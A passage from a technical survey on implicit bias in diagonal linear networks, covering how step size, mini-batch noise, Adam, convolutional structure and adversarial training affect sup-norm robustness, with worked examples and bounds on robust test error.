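*Implicit Bias of the Step Size in Linear Diagonal Neural Networks* (Nacson, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2022) shows that large steps can help when the features do not have mean zero, by moving training from the kernel regime to the rich regime. The shrinkage factor may explain why the two results differ. If all features share a large mean, every g_i contains the same large term, the mean times the total residual. All starting sizes then shrink by similar amounts, which is equivalent to lowering α. Large steps therefore improve robustness when they shrink all starting sizes about equally,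 and can reduce it when they mainly shrink those of the useful features.

### Noise from mini-batches

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a few randomly chosen training points. The shrinkage factor is then 1 − 4η²ĝ_i², where ĝ_i is the value of g_i on the mini-batch. The average of ĝ_i² is g_i² plus the variance of the sampling noise, so noise always adds to the average shrinkage. Shrinkage can continue even when the full gradient is zero, because the gradients of individual points can cancel without each being zero, and it stops only when the network fits every point.

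For mini-batches of one point with residual e, ĝ_i = e·x_i. If the size of a feature is roughly unrelated to the size of the residuals, the average of ĝ_i² is about 2L·m_i, where L is the average of ½e² over the training set and m_i is the mean square of feature i. Over a whole run, α² shrinks by a factor of about

exp(−8η² m_i ΣL),

where the sum runs over all steps. Unlike the shrinkage from full-batch steps, this factor does not depend on how useful a feature is. If all features have the same mean square, the noise lowers α by the same factor for all of them and moves the solution towards the smallest-L1 fit. For m_i = 1, a thousand steps of size 0.05 at an average loss of 0.1 reduce α² by a factor of about 7.4, and α by 2.7.

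The sum also shows that SGD shrinks α more when the loss falls slowly. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) presents this effect as a provable benefit of stochasticity. Even and colleagues find that large steps consistently help SGD, but not full-batch gradient descent, on sparse regression problems. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut extend their perturbed-start analysis to SGD at greater depth and prove that the loss goes to zero with probability one.

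This benefit depends on how the features are scaled. In data like the running example, where the strong feature is ten times as large as the weak ones, its exponent is a hundred times as large. The noise then penalizes the strong feature more than the others, as large full-batch steps do. Standardizing the features would avoid this, but it would also change which perturbations count as small, because a radius of ε would then correspond to a different change in each original feature.

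All these results are for the squared loss. In classification with the exponential loss, the gradients fall roughly like 1/t under a constant step size, so the sum of their squares is finite. Noise and finite steps can therefore shrink the effective initialization only by a limited factor, however long training runs.

### Sign descent and Adam spread the weight

Sign descent moves every parameter by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss, regardless of the size of its gradient. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. When gradients change slowly, this ratio is close to 1 or −1, so Adam behaves like sign descent.

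Gronich and Vardi (2026) show in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* that, in classification, sign descent and Adam lead to KKT points of the same margin problem as gradient descent, but with the largest absolute parameter in place of the L2 norm. Their theorems cover models whose output is smooth in the parameters and scales as a power of them, including diagonal networks. For Adam, the theorem requires the learning rate to fall fast enough and assumes that the parameter direction converges to one with a positive margin.

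Adam maximizes a quantity called the L-infinity margin, which divides the smallest score by a power of the largest parameter, whereas the sup-norm margin divides it by the L1 norm of w. The L-infinity margin can therefore be large when the sup-norm margin is small.

On a diagonal network, a bound M on the magnitude of every parameter limits each |w_i| to M^D. The network reaches this limit when one of the two parameters for w_i has magnitude M and the other is zero. For a given w, the largest parameter magnitude can therefore be as small as (max|w_i|)^(1/D), but no smaller. Minimizing the largest parameter magnitude is thus equivalent to minimizing the largest |w_i| at any depth.

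The same argument applies to other optimizers. Coordinate descent corresponds to the sum of absolute parameters. This gives the following problems for w:

| Optimizer | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | L1 norm | L(1/2) quasi-norm | L(1/3) quasi-norm |
| Gradient descent | L2 norm | L1 norm | L(2/3) quasi-norm |
| Sign descent, Adam with a fast-falling rate | largest \|w_i\| | largest \|w_i\| | largest \|w_i\| |

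Going from depth 1 to depth 2 improves sup-norm robustness with gradient descent, but not with sign descent or Adam.

In the running example, the largest weight is smallest when all 101 weights equal 1/11, which gives w·x = (1 + 10)/11 = 1. The L1 norm is then 101/11, or about 9.2, so the sup-norm margin is 11/101, or about 0.11. This is below the L2 max-margin classifier's 0.18 and far below the best value of 1. Minimizing the largest weight gives the most robustness to perturbations with bounded L1 norm, because the L1 norm is dual to the sup norm. It gives poor robustness to sup-norm perturbations because it spreads weight over as many features as possible.

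Minimizing the largest weight can reduce the sup-norm margin by a factor approaching the number of features d, compared with about √d/2 for the L2 solution. For example, if each weak feature had the value 0.001 instead of 0.1, all 101 weights would be 1/1.1 and the margin would be about 0.011. The L2 solution would give the weak features almost no weight and have a margin of 0.91. With few features, the reduction can be small. On the earlier two-point dataset with features (1, 0, 0.45) and (0, 1, 0.45), equal weights give a margin of 0.483, while the best possible margin is 0.5.

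### KKT points and the actual path

The theorems identify KKT points, and a diagonal network has many of them. In the running example, giving any set of features equal positive weights and setting the remaining parameters to zero produces a KKT point of Adam's problem at depth 2 and above, because a parameter at zero has no gradient. Even the L1 max-margin classifier, which puts all its weight on the strong feature, is a KKT point. The theorems alone therefore do not show that Adam harms robustness here.

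When all features in this example have equal parameters, as they do at the start, the gradients for the strong feature are exactly ten times those for a weak one. Adam divides by the typical size of each parameter's gradients, so this factor of ten cancels and all features receive the same update. Their weights therefore stay equal throughout training, and the sup-norm margin is 11/101 from the first step on.

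This calculation holds for every α, every depth, every learning-rate schedule and both kinds of loss. It omits only the small constant that practical versions of Adam add to the denominator for stability. With α = 0.01, gradient descent on the same depth-2 network reaches a margin of 0.996 at a loss of 10⁻³, about nine times as large.

Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, also produces equal weights in this example. It replaces the running average of each layer's gradient matrix with the nearest orthogonal matrix. For a diagonal matrix, this leaves only the signs of the diagonal entries, so Muon on diagonal layers is sign descent with momentum. Gronich and Vardi show that adding only momentum to gradient descent still leads to KKT points of the same L2 problem, given a suitably decreasing learning rate and the same assumption about convergence.

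### Adam's bias depends on its learning-rate schedule

With several training points, Adam's late behaviour depends on how fast the learning rate falls. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, consider rates proportional to t^p and find three ranges:

| Depth 2 | Depth 3 | What Adam minimizes late in training |
|---|---|---|
| p < −1/2 | p < −2/3 | largest parameter |
| −1/2 ≤ p ≤ 0 | −2/3 ≤ p ≤ −1/6 | largest parameter, if the gradient direction converges to a vector without zeros |
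| p > 0 | p > −1/6 | weighted L2 norm of the parameters |

As before, "minimizes" means that the limits are KKT points. The results in the first two rows assume that the parameters converge in direction, while the result in the third row covers every limiting direction. All three assume that the loss goes to zero with a positive margin.

A constant learning rate (p = 0) is in the last row at depth 3 and above. At depth 2 it is on the boundary, where the result holds only under a condition that diagonal networks often don't meet. One of the two parameters behind each weight usually shrinks to zero, and its gradient vanishes relative to the others. The implicit bias of Adam at a constant rate on a depth-2 diagonal network with general data therefore remains an open question.

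In the last row, each parameter's weight in the norm is the limit of the square root of Adam's average squared gradient, after correcting for its overall decay. These weights depend on the training path. Gronich and Vardi prove that for fully connected linear networks, no single convex function of the parameters describes the bias in this range. For a network with one hidden unit per layer, they construct datasets on which changing only the starting point changes the final direction.

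On a diagonal network of depth D, the weighted problem amounts to minimizing Σ c_i|w_i|^(2/D), where c_i is larger for features with larger gradients. In the running example, c_i is proportional to x_i, so it is ten times as large for the strong feature as for a weak one. This offsets the advantage that plain gradient descent gives the strong feature. Equal weights again satisfy the first-order conditions, which agrees with the direct calculation.

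Adam also lowers the loss much faster than gradient descent. In the last two rows, except at the lower endpoint of the middle range, log(1/L) eventually grows by −½log β₂ per step, where β₂ is the decay factor of the average squared gradient. With the common value β₂ = 0.999, a million steps would bring the loss to about 10⁻²¹⁷. Adam thus avoids the slow fall in loss that delays gradient descent's approach to the L1 solution, but in the running example the sup-norm margin stays at 0.11 however low the loss falls.

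Experiments with nonlinear networks support the predicted biases. Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using a learning rate that fell quickly. Adam and sign descent with momentum reached the largest margins relative to the largest parameter, and gradient descent reached the largest margin relative to the L2 norm. In three-layer networks, schedules that fell faster gave Adam a larger margin relative to the largest parameter. This ordering persisted with a stability constant of 10⁻⁸, although that constant eventually makes Adam behave more like gradient descent. Neither set of experiments perturbed the inputs, and the first paper lists adversarial robustness among its open questions.

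## Why the effect depends on the coordinates in which the network is diagonal

Diagonal linear networks gain robustness to sup-norm perturbations from depth because their layers act on each input feature separately, and a sup-norm bound also limits each feature separately. If the layers mix the features, depth either no longer improves robustness or improves it against a different kind of perturbation.

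### Fully connected networks treat all directions alike

In a fully connected linear network of depth D, the score is W_D···W₁x, where the W_k are unrestricted matrices and W_D is a single row. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the exponential loss leads to the L2 max-margin classifier at every depth. They assumed that the loss goes to zero and that the parameters and the loss gradients converge in direction.

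The smallest parameter norm that produces a given w explains why depth drops out. The length of w is at most the product of the layers' norms, where the norm of a layer is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the sum of all squared parameters is therefore at least

D‖w‖₂^(2/D),

and suitable layers attain this value. The expression increases with ‖w‖₂ at every D, so minimizing it always means minimizing the L2 norm. In a diagonal network, by contrast, the corresponding penalty, the sum of |w_i|^(2/D), changes with depth.

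A symmetry argument also covers the rest of training. Suppose we replace every input x with Rx, where R is a rotation matrix, and replace W₁ with W₁Rᵀ. All scores and parameter norms stay the same, and each gradient step is the rotated version of the original step, so the trained predictor rotates with the data. When the first layer starts with independent Gaussian weights of equal variance, the rotated initial weights are as likely as the original ones. So no depth, width, initialization scale or training time can give the network a built-in bias toward the original feature axes.

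Sup-norm robustness depends on the coordinate axes. A perturbation that changes each of d features by ε has sup norm ε, but rotating it onto a single axis raises its sup norm to ε√d. Training a diagonal network can also depend on the axes, because compensating for a rotation R of the inputs would require replacing the first-layer weights W₁ with W₁Rᵀ, which is generally not diagonal. Sign descent and Adam break the rotation symmetry even in a fully connected network, because they rescale each parameter's update separately.

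In the running example, with the single training point x = (1, 0.1, ..., 0.1), every gradient with respect to W₁ is a column vector times xᵀ. If W₁ starts at zero and the later layers do not multiply to zero, w is a multiple of x after the first step and remains one. The sup-norm margin is then 0.18 for any depth, initialization scale or loss. In a diagonal network, a small α brings this margin close to 1.

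### How the layers align

Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, proved the fully connected result without assuming convergence. They require a starting point where the gradient is not zero and the loss is no higher than that of the zero predictor. Their proof uses the fact that, under gradient flow, the matrix

W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} − W_kW_kᵀ

keeps its starting value for every pair of neighbouring layers.

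The last layer is a single row, so W_DᵀW_D has rank one. By the conservation law, W_{D−1}W_{D−1}ᵀ is therefore a rank-one matrix plus a constant matrix. All layers grow without bound on separable data, so the constant matrix becomes negligible and layer D − 1 is nearly rank one too, with its output direction aligned with the row of the last layer. The same argument applies to each earlier layer, so the whole network reduces to one direction in input space, multiplied by a growing number.

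For the exponential and logistic losses, Ji and Telgarsky show that this direction converges to the L2 max-margin classifier for almost every dataset whose support vectors span the same space as all the data. They prove similar results for gradient descent with suitably decreasing step sizes. In a simulation on two-dimensional data, a four-layer network and a plain linear classifier ended at the same separator.

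At depth 2, we can compare the speeds directly with those of a diagonal network. If the layers start balanced, meaning that the conserved matrix is zero, the chain rule gives

dw/dt = ‖w‖₂(g + (g·n)n),

where g = −∇L(w) and n is the unit vector in the direction of w. Growth still speeds up as the weights get larger, but the speed depends on the length of w and not on its individual entries. Changes along w happen twice as fast as changes at right angles to it, and all directions at right angles have the same speed. A feature with a large weight therefore has no advantage of its own over a feature with a small one.

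These results are for networks with a single output. Gunasekar and colleagues note that earlier work implies that with several outputs, a two-layer fully connected network, unlike a single layer, favours a small nuclear norm of the overall weight matrix. Depth therefore changes the solution in this case, but rotating the inputs leaves the nuclear norm unchanged, so this bias does not favour the original features either.

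### Networks that are diagonal in another basis

If a network rotates its input x by a fixed matrix U and then applies a diagonal network, its predictor w satisfies w·x = (Uw)·(Ux). Training it is therefore the same as training a diagonal network with predictor Uw on the data Ux. The earlier results on depth and initialization scale still hold, with the L1 norm of Uw replacing the L1 norm of w.

U also determines which perturbations the predictor is robust to. By the dual-norm argument, a small ‖Uw‖₁ protects against perturbations δ for which every entry of Uδ is at most ε in absolute value. These are the sup-norm perturbations of the original features only if U does nothing more than reorder the axes or flip their signs.

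*A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) describes a class of networks that behave like diagonal ones after a fixed change of basis. The class includes diagonal networks themselves and linear convolutional networks whose filters are as long as the input.

### Convolutions are diagonal in frequency

A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position of its input. Gunasekar and colleagues study circular convolutions, in which the filter wraps around from the end of the input to the beginning. Their network has D − 1 such layers, followed by an ordinary linear output layer. Like diagonal networks, it can represent every linear predictor, so any difference in its solution comes from training.

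The discrete Fourier transform writes a vector as a sum of waves. The coefficient of w at frequency k is

ŵ_k = (1/√d) Σ w_p exp(−2πi·pk/d),

where p runs over the positions from 0 to d − 1. Shifting a wave around the circle changes only its phase, so a circular convolution multiplies each wave by a single complex number. With a factor of 1/√d in the convolution, |ŵ_k| is the product of the absolute values of the layers' coefficients at frequency k. The transform preserves Euclidean lengths, so gradient descent on the filters is also gradient descent on their Fourier coefficients. The network is therefore diagonal in frequency.

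At depth 2, Gunasekar and colleagues show that gradient descent leads to the separating w with the smallest Σ|ŵ_k|, the L1 norm of the Fourier coefficients. The result requires the assumptions of the fully connected theorem and convergence of the coefficients' phases. Deeper networks have the L(2/D) limit described earlier.

Faghri and colleagues conclude that the depth-2 network has the best possible robustness to perturbations whose Fourier coefficients all have absolute value at most ε. The largest ε at which no training point changes class, which we can call the Fourier margin, is the smallest y(w·x) in the training set divided by Σ|ŵ_k|.

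Changing a single pixel by c changes every Fourier coefficient by only c/√d, while brightening every pixel by ε changes one coefficient by ε√d and leaves the others unchanged. A classifier with Fourier margin r therefore withstands single-pixel changes of up to r√d, but the margin guarantees robustness to sup-norm perturbations only up to r/√d. For 100 pixels, the first radius is 100 times the second.

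Practical convolutional networks usually have filters much shorter than the input, and Gunasekar and colleagues leave open which penalty on w such filters produce. Their theorem extends directly to two-dimensional images, and they expect similar behaviour when the convolution pads the edges with zeros instead of wrapping around.

### A worked case with four pixels

Suppose the only training point has four pixels, x = (1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), and is labeled +1. Its Fourier coefficients are (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4). The first pixel has the largest value, while the largest Fourier coefficient is at frequency zero, which corresponds to average brightness.

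| Classifier | Weights | Sup-norm margin | Fourier margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 max-margin | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.50 |
| L2 max-margin | (0.89, 0.18, 0.18, 0.18) | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Smallest L1 norm of Fourier coefficients | (0.625, 0.625, 0.625, 0.625) | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The frequency-sparse classifier has equal weights on all pixels. Darkening every pixel by 0.45 flips its prediction but not that of the L1 max-margin classifier. Lowering only the first pixel by 1.1 flips the L1 max-margin classifier's prediction, with its score falling to −0.1, while the frequency-sparse classifier's score stays positive at 0.31.

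The initialization scale α then has opposite effects on sup-norm robustness in the two networks. To start a convolutional network at w = 0, we can subtract the output of one depth-2 network from that of another and start all layers at (2α, 0, 0, 0), which makes every Fourier coefficient equal to α. The earlier sinh formula then applies with the Fourier coefficients of x as features. At a loss of 10⁻³, it gives these margins:

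| α | Diagonal in pixels: sup-norm margin | Convolutional: sup-norm margin | Convolutional: Fourier margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 0.9997 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

When the initialization scale α is large, both networks are in the kernel regime and find the L2 max-margin classifier. Reducing α makes each network's classifier sparse in the basis where that network is diagonal. For the convolutional network, this raises the Fourier margin but reduces the sup-norm margin from 0.70 to 0.40, so a fully connected network would be more robust to sup-norm attacks.

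If we arrange the 101 features of the running example in a circle, the strongest frequency is again zero. The convolutional network's limit is then a classifier with equal weights, and its sup-norm margin is 0.11, the same as Adam's on a diagonal network. In the worst case, the frequency-sparse solution's sup-norm margin is smaller than the best possible one by a factor approaching d.

Sparsity in frequency does not always reduce sup-norm robustness. For the point x = (1, 0.1, −1, 0.1), the strongest wave is (1, 0, −1, 0), which is also sparse in pixels. The frequency-sparse solution puts weights of 0.5 and −0.5 on the first and third pixels. Its sup-norm margin is 1, the best possible value, compared with 0.92 for the L2 max-margin classifier.

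### Experiments on synthetic data

In their comparison of optimizers, Faghri and colleagues tested how these biases affect robustness to each type of attack. They drew n training points with d = 100 independent standard Gaussian features and labeled them with a random linear separator. They varied d/n from 1 to 32, so n ranged from 100 down to about 3. They trained for up to 10,000 steps and tuned each method's learning rates and penalty strengths.

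For each trained classifier, they generated attacks of increasing radius and recorded the largest ε at which every training point kept its class. The most robust methods were:

| Bound on the perturbation | Best optimizer | Best explicit penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sup norm | Coordinate descent | L1 norm |
| L2 norm | Gradient descent | L2 norm |
| L1 norm | Sign descent | Largest absolute weight |

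Each optimizer did best against the attack that its implicit bias matches, and the gaps widened with d/n for every type of attack. The paper plots the tolerated radii without listing them, but we can calculate the gap for a single Gaussian point at d/n = 100, just beyond the tested range. The best sup-norm margin is the largest |x_i|, typically about 2.7. The L2 max-margin classifier has a margin of ‖x‖₂²/‖x‖₁, or about 1.25, and sign descent has a margin of ‖x‖₁/d, or about 0.8. The L1 solution is therefore about 2.2 times as robust as the L2 solution, a substantial difference but well below the worst-case factor of 5.5 for 100 features.

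Coordinate descent fell slightly short of the exact solution from a convex solver. Faghri and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of steps, since coordinate descent approaches the L1 solution more slowly than gradient descent does the L2 solution. The explicit L1 penalty also left a small gap, because the theory requires a vanishingly small penalty and numerical errors prevented them from using one.

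The sup-norm results confirm that training methods with a bias towards a small L1 norm produce robust classifiers in a realistic number of steps. They provide no evidence about α or depth in a diagonal network, because these methods trained the weights of a linear classifier directly. The experiments also measured robustness only on training points.

They came closest to testing a diagonal network when they trained a two-layer linear convolutional network with gradient descent and attacked it with Fourier-bounded perturbations. Its Fourier margin slowly approached the maximum but had not quite reached it when training ended. In *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning*, Faghri (2022) investigated this gap further and ruled out errors in the Fourier transform's scaling, the numerical precision and the convolution code. The gap appeared to come from finite training time, and its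 size depended on the initialization scale and the learning rate.

The theory of diagonal networks predicts this, since a network with a larger α must reach a much lower loss before it finds the sparse solution. For d = 2, Faghri closed the gap by tuning the initialization scale. In that case the Fourier coefficients are the sum and difference of the two inputs, divided by √2, so the network is a diagonal network with its axes rotated by 45 degrees. For d = 100, he had more difficulty finding a suitable scale. He does not report how the margin varied with the scale, so the experiment supports the claim that α affects robustness but does not measure the size of the effect.

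## Adversarial training of diagonal networks and robustness on unseen data

The networks so far were trained on clean data, and their robustness was a side effect of implicit bias. Adversarial training targets robustness directly by minimizing the loss on the worst perturbation of each training point within a radius ε. With plain linear weights, this changes which classifier gradient descent finds. With a depth-2 diagonal network, gradient descent converges to the same classifier as in clean training, and adversarial training mainly speeds up convergence. Whether that classifier is also more robust on new inputs depends on the data.

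### The worst-case loss

For a nonlinear network, finding the worst perturbation takes a numerical search at every training step. For a linear predictor, the lowest score within radius ε is y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁, so the worst exponential loss on a training point is

exp(−y(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁).

The logistic loss has the same exponent inside log(1 + exp(·)). Because the term ε‖w‖₁ is the same for all points, the average adversarial loss is

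L_adv(w) = exp(ε‖w‖₁) L(w).

Taking logarithms shows that adversarial training minimizes log L(w) + ε‖w‖₁, which looks like ordinary training with an L1 penalty. Let ε* be the largest sup-norm margin that any linear classifier has on the training set. When ε is below ε*, many directions still separate all the perturbed points, and L_adv goes to zero along each of them. The penalty alone therefore does not determine the classifier, and the direction that training finds still depends on the implicit bias.

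Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, show that this changes when ε exceeds ε*. The adversarial loss then has a unique finite minimizer, which gradient flow reaches from any positive α and at any depth because the loss is convex in w and every predictor weight keeps a minimum speed. But no linear classifier can correctly classify every training point under all perturbations of that size.

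The gradient shows how the penalty acts during training:

−∇L_adv(w) = L_adv(w) (x̄ − ε sign(w)).

Here x̄ is the average of the vectors yx over the training set, with each example weighted in proportion to exp(−y(w·x)). Ordinary training has the same formula without the ε term. A feature's weight can therefore grow only if |x̄_i| exceeds ε, and if |x̄_i| is below ε, training pushes the weight back towards zero.

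### Plain linear weights

In the running example, x = (1, 0.1, ..., 0.1), and x̄ always equals x. When ε < 0.1, gradient flow on plain weights moves along (1 − ε, 0.1 − ε, ..., 0.1 − ε). Raising ε from 0 to 0.05 makes the strong weight grow 19 times as fast as each weak one instead of 10 times, and increases the sup-norm margin from 0.18 to 0.24. At ε = 0.09, the margin is 0.53. For any radius from 0.1 up to 1, the weak weights stay at zero, and the plain linear model finds the L1 max-margin classifier.

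Li and colleagues derive the limit for any separable dataset. Gradient descent on plain weights converges in direction to the w with the smallest L2 norm that satisfies

y(w·x) ≥ 1 + ε‖w‖₁

on every training point. The same direction minimizes ‖w‖₂ + λ‖w‖₁ under the ordinary constraint y(w·x) ≥ 1, for some λ that depends on ε and the data. Adversarial training therefore adds an L1 term to the L2 bias of gradient descent without removing the L2 term.

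Their proof requires step sizes exponentially small in √d. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, prove convergence to the same limit for the logistic loss and any constant step size. They also show that after t steps, the distance between the current direction and the limit is at most of order ln ln t / ln t, compared with 1/√(ln t) in the earlier result.

This rate is the best possible, because on the points (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labeled +1, with ε = 1/4, the distance is asymptotically equal to ln ln t / ln t, which is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. Adversarial training against sup-norm perturbations therefore settles on its final direction about as slowly as ordinary training.

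The adversarial loss can also behave worse than the ordinary loss. For every radius ε below 2 and every large enough number of steps T, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which no constant step size brings the loss after T steps below a fixed constant that depends only on ε. The dataset resembles the running example, with a single point that has one feature of size 2 and a huge number of tiny ones. The limiting classifier uses only the large feature, but each finite step carries the tiny weights past zero, and the next step pushes them back. Each oscillation is small, but together they add enough to ‖w‖₁ to outweigh the progress on the large feature. If training continues forever on this dataset, the loss rises at infinitely many steps.

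The construction shows that no single bound on convergence time holds for all datasets with the same robust margin. This does not contradict the convergence theorem, because for a fixed dataset the loss still goes to zero at a rate of about 1/t.

### When the attack matches the implicit bias

Li and colleagues also studied adversarial training against perturbations of bounded Euclidean length. The L2 max-margin classifier is the most robust one against these. Both ordinary and adversarial training on plain weights converge to it, but adversarial training can converge faster. If the perturbation radius approaches the largest possible Euclidean margin at a suitable rate as the planned number of steps T increases, one minus the cosine of the angle to the final direction shrinks roughly like 1/√T. With ordinary training, it shrinks only at a rate of about 1/log T.

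A depth-2 diagonal network has the analogous relation to sup-norm perturbations. This is based on a theorem by Lv and Zhu in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, which extends the KKT result of Lyu and Li to adversarial training. The theorem applies to networks whose output scales as a power of their parameters, provided that the adversarial loss goes to zero and multiplying all parameters by a constant does not change the worst perturbation.

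Tsilivis and colleagues show that the diagonal network meets the scaling condition. Its worst perturbation is −ε y sign(w), which depends only on the signs of the predictor weights. The parameters therefore converge in direction to a KKT point of minimizing ‖u‖₂ subject to the robust constraint. At depth 2, this problem has the same optimal value, up to a constant factor, as minimizing

‖w‖₁ subject to y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁ ≥ 1

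on every training point.

They assume that the adversarial loss goes to zero. For gradient flow with an equal start, this follows from the same argument as the earlier bound on the training loss. With γ_ε as the largest Euclidean margin on the perturbed data, it gives

L_adv(t) ≤ 1/(1 + 2D²α^(2D−2)γ_ε²t)

for every ε below ε*.

The KKT point need not be the L1 solution, as Vardi and colleagues showed for ordinary training. When ordinary training starts from positive values, the mirror flow theorem guarantees the L1 solution. Tsilivis and colleagues expect that the techniques of Moroshko and colleagues would give the same guarantee for adversarial training, but they do not prove it.

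### Why the L1 direction does not change

Subtracting ε‖w‖₁ from every score has no effect on which direction has the largest sup-norm margin. For any w,

(min y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁)/‖w‖₁ = min y(w·x)/‖w‖₁ − ε,

where the minimum runs over the training set. The right-hand side is the ordinary sup-norm margin minus a constant, so the same w maximizes both sides.

Only the length of the solution changes. If z is an L1 max-margin classifier, then ‖z‖₁ = 1/ε*, and the solution of the adversarial problem is

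z · ε*/(ε* − ε).

Ordinary and adversarial training of a depth-2 network therefore approach the same limit if both reach the optimal solution of their problem and that solution is unique. When the weights are trained directly, subtracting ε‖w‖₁ changes the direction, because ε‖w‖₁ is not a constant multiple of the L2 norm.

At finite loss, adversarial training still makes a difference. In the running example at depth 2, the sinh formula holds with each feature reduced by ε, as long as ε is below 0.1:

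w_i = 2α² sinh(s(x_i − ε)).

Stopping when the training loss reaches 10⁻³ gives these sup-norm margins, where the training loss is L for ordinary training and L_adv for adversarial training:

| Model | Ordinary training | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.09 | ε from 0.1 to below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weights | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Depth 2, α = 1 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Depth 2, α = 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1 |
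| Depth 2, α = 0.01 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.9997 | 1 |

Adversarial training helps most when α is large and ordinary training would stop near the L2 solution. With α = 0.01, it can add little. The results in the last column depend on this example's setup, in which all the weak features have the same size and drop out together at ε = 0.1.

Adversarial training also makes the weights larger at a given loss. Reaching a loss of L_adv requires an L1 norm of at least log(1/L_adv)/(ε* − ε), up to a correction for the number of training points. At ε = 0.99ε*, this minimum norm is 100 times the minimum for ordinary training at the same loss. At depth 2, increasing the norm 100 times has the same effect on the direction as dividing α by 10. A radius close to the maximum therefore moves the network out of the kernel regime before the loss gets very low.

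### A minimum margin at every depth

For deeper networks, the theorem of Lv and Zhu leads to minimizing the L(2/D) quasi-norm under the robust constraint, and the minimizer can change with ε. On the earlier two-point dataset, (1, 0, 0.45) and (0, 1, 0.45), the L(2/3) minimizer without perturbations uses only the shared feature, which is less robust than using the two private features. With the robust constraint, the minimizer switches to the private features once ε exceeds about 0.33. Adversarial training then avoids the sparser solution's robustness disadvantage, at least for the global minimum.

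A simpler guarantee holds for any depth, initialization and optimizer, without the KKT theorem. If the average adversarial loss on n training points falls below 1/n, the loss on each point is below 1. Every exponent is then negative, so y(w·x) exceeds ε‖w‖₁ on every point, and the sup-norm margin is larger than ε.

Adversarial training prevents the earlier failure at depth 3 on the points (1, 0.2) and (0.3, 1), where ordinary training from α = 0.01 ended with a sup-norm margin of 0.30. With ε = 0.4, adversarial training drives its loss to zero by the bound above, so the final margin must be at least 0.4. The network can no longer rely on the first feature alone, because a perturbation of size 0.4 could then move the second point to the wrong side.

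### Why all methods agree at the largest radius

The closer ε gets to ε*, the less the implicit bias matters for the training margin. Every classifier that separates the perturbed points has a sup-norm margin between ε and ε*, so the margins of two such classifiers differ by at most ε* − ε. As ε approaches ε*, every method that finds such a classifier approaches the set of L1 max-margin classifiers, whichever norm it minimizes.

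Tsilivis and colleagues state as a lemma that at ε = ε*, the best possible worst-case score is zero, because at least one perturbed point touches the boundary. Every classifier that puts no perturbed point on the wrong side attains this score and is therefore optimal for every choice of norm. Li and colleagues observe the same for gradient descent on plain weights, which approaches the largest sup-norm margin as the radius approaches its maximum.

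The agreement is about margins on the training set. If several classifiers share the largest sup-norm margin, methods can still approach different classifiers, and those classifiers may perform differently on new inputs.

### What the bounds predict for new inputs

A large training margin is useful only if it carries over to unseen data. Yin and colleagues (2019) and Awasthi and colleagues (2020) recommended keeping the L1 norm small when training against sup-norm attacks, because this removes a factor that grows with the number of features. Tsilivis and colleagues show that the better norm to keep small also depends on the data.

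They assume that a "teacher", a linear classifier with weights w*, labels the data and that no perturbation within radius ε moves an input across the teacher's boundary. They then consider classifiers that maximize the robust margin among those whose L1 norm, or alternatively L2 norm, is no larger than the teacher's. With this limit, each class includes a classifier that fits all the perturbed training points.

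Their bounds on the robust test error, which is the share of new inputs that some perturbation within radius ε makes the classifier get wrong, are of order

(1/√n)(max‖x‖_∞ ‖w*‖₁ √(log d) + ε‖w*‖₁) for the L1 norm,

(1/√n)(max‖x‖₂ ‖w*‖₂ + ε√d ‖w*‖₂) for the L2 norm.

Both also contain a term of order 1/√n that does not depend on the norm. In each line, the part without ε measures how easily the classifiers can overfit clean data, and the part with ε measures how much a perturbation can add to that. The factor √d appears because a limit on the L2 norm allows an L1 norm up to √d times as large.

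To compare the bounds, Tsilivis and colleagues assume entries of ordinary size and consider teachers and inputs that are either dense (most entries nonzero) or k-sparse (about k nonzero entries). The table shows the main terms, omitting constants and the division by √n. The numbers in brackets are for d = 512 and k = 4.

| Teacher | Inputs | L1 bound | L2 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | d√(log d) + εd (1,280 + 512ε) | d + εd (512 + 512ε) |
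| k-sparse | Dense | k√(log d) + εk (10 + 4ε) | √(kd) + ε√(kd) (45 + 45ε) |
| Dense | k-sparse | d√(log d) + εd (1,280 + 512ε) | √(kd) + εd (45 + 512ε) |
| k-sparse | k-sparse | k√(log d) + εk (10 + 4ε) | k + ε√(kd) (4 + 45ε) |

With a sparse teacher and dense inputs, a small L1 norm is better even without perturbations, and its absolute advantage grows with ε. When both the teacher and the inputs are sparse, the L1 and L2 norms give similar bounds on clean data, but the L2 bound worsens faster as ε grows. With the numbers in the table, these bounds cross at ε of about 0.15, so robustness to larger perturbations requires a different implicit bias than clean accuracy does.

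A small L2 norm is better when the teacher is dense and the inputs are sparse. The clean term is much smaller for the L2 norm, and the perturbation term is the same for both norms because a dense teacher requires a large L1 norm in either case. A sparse classifier would ignore many features that determine the labels of new inputs. In this case, a small α could give a diagonal network a larger sup-norm margin on the training set but make it less robust on new data.

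When both the teacher and the inputs are dense, the L2 bound is smaller by a logarithmic factor on clean data, and the two bounds become similar as ε grows.

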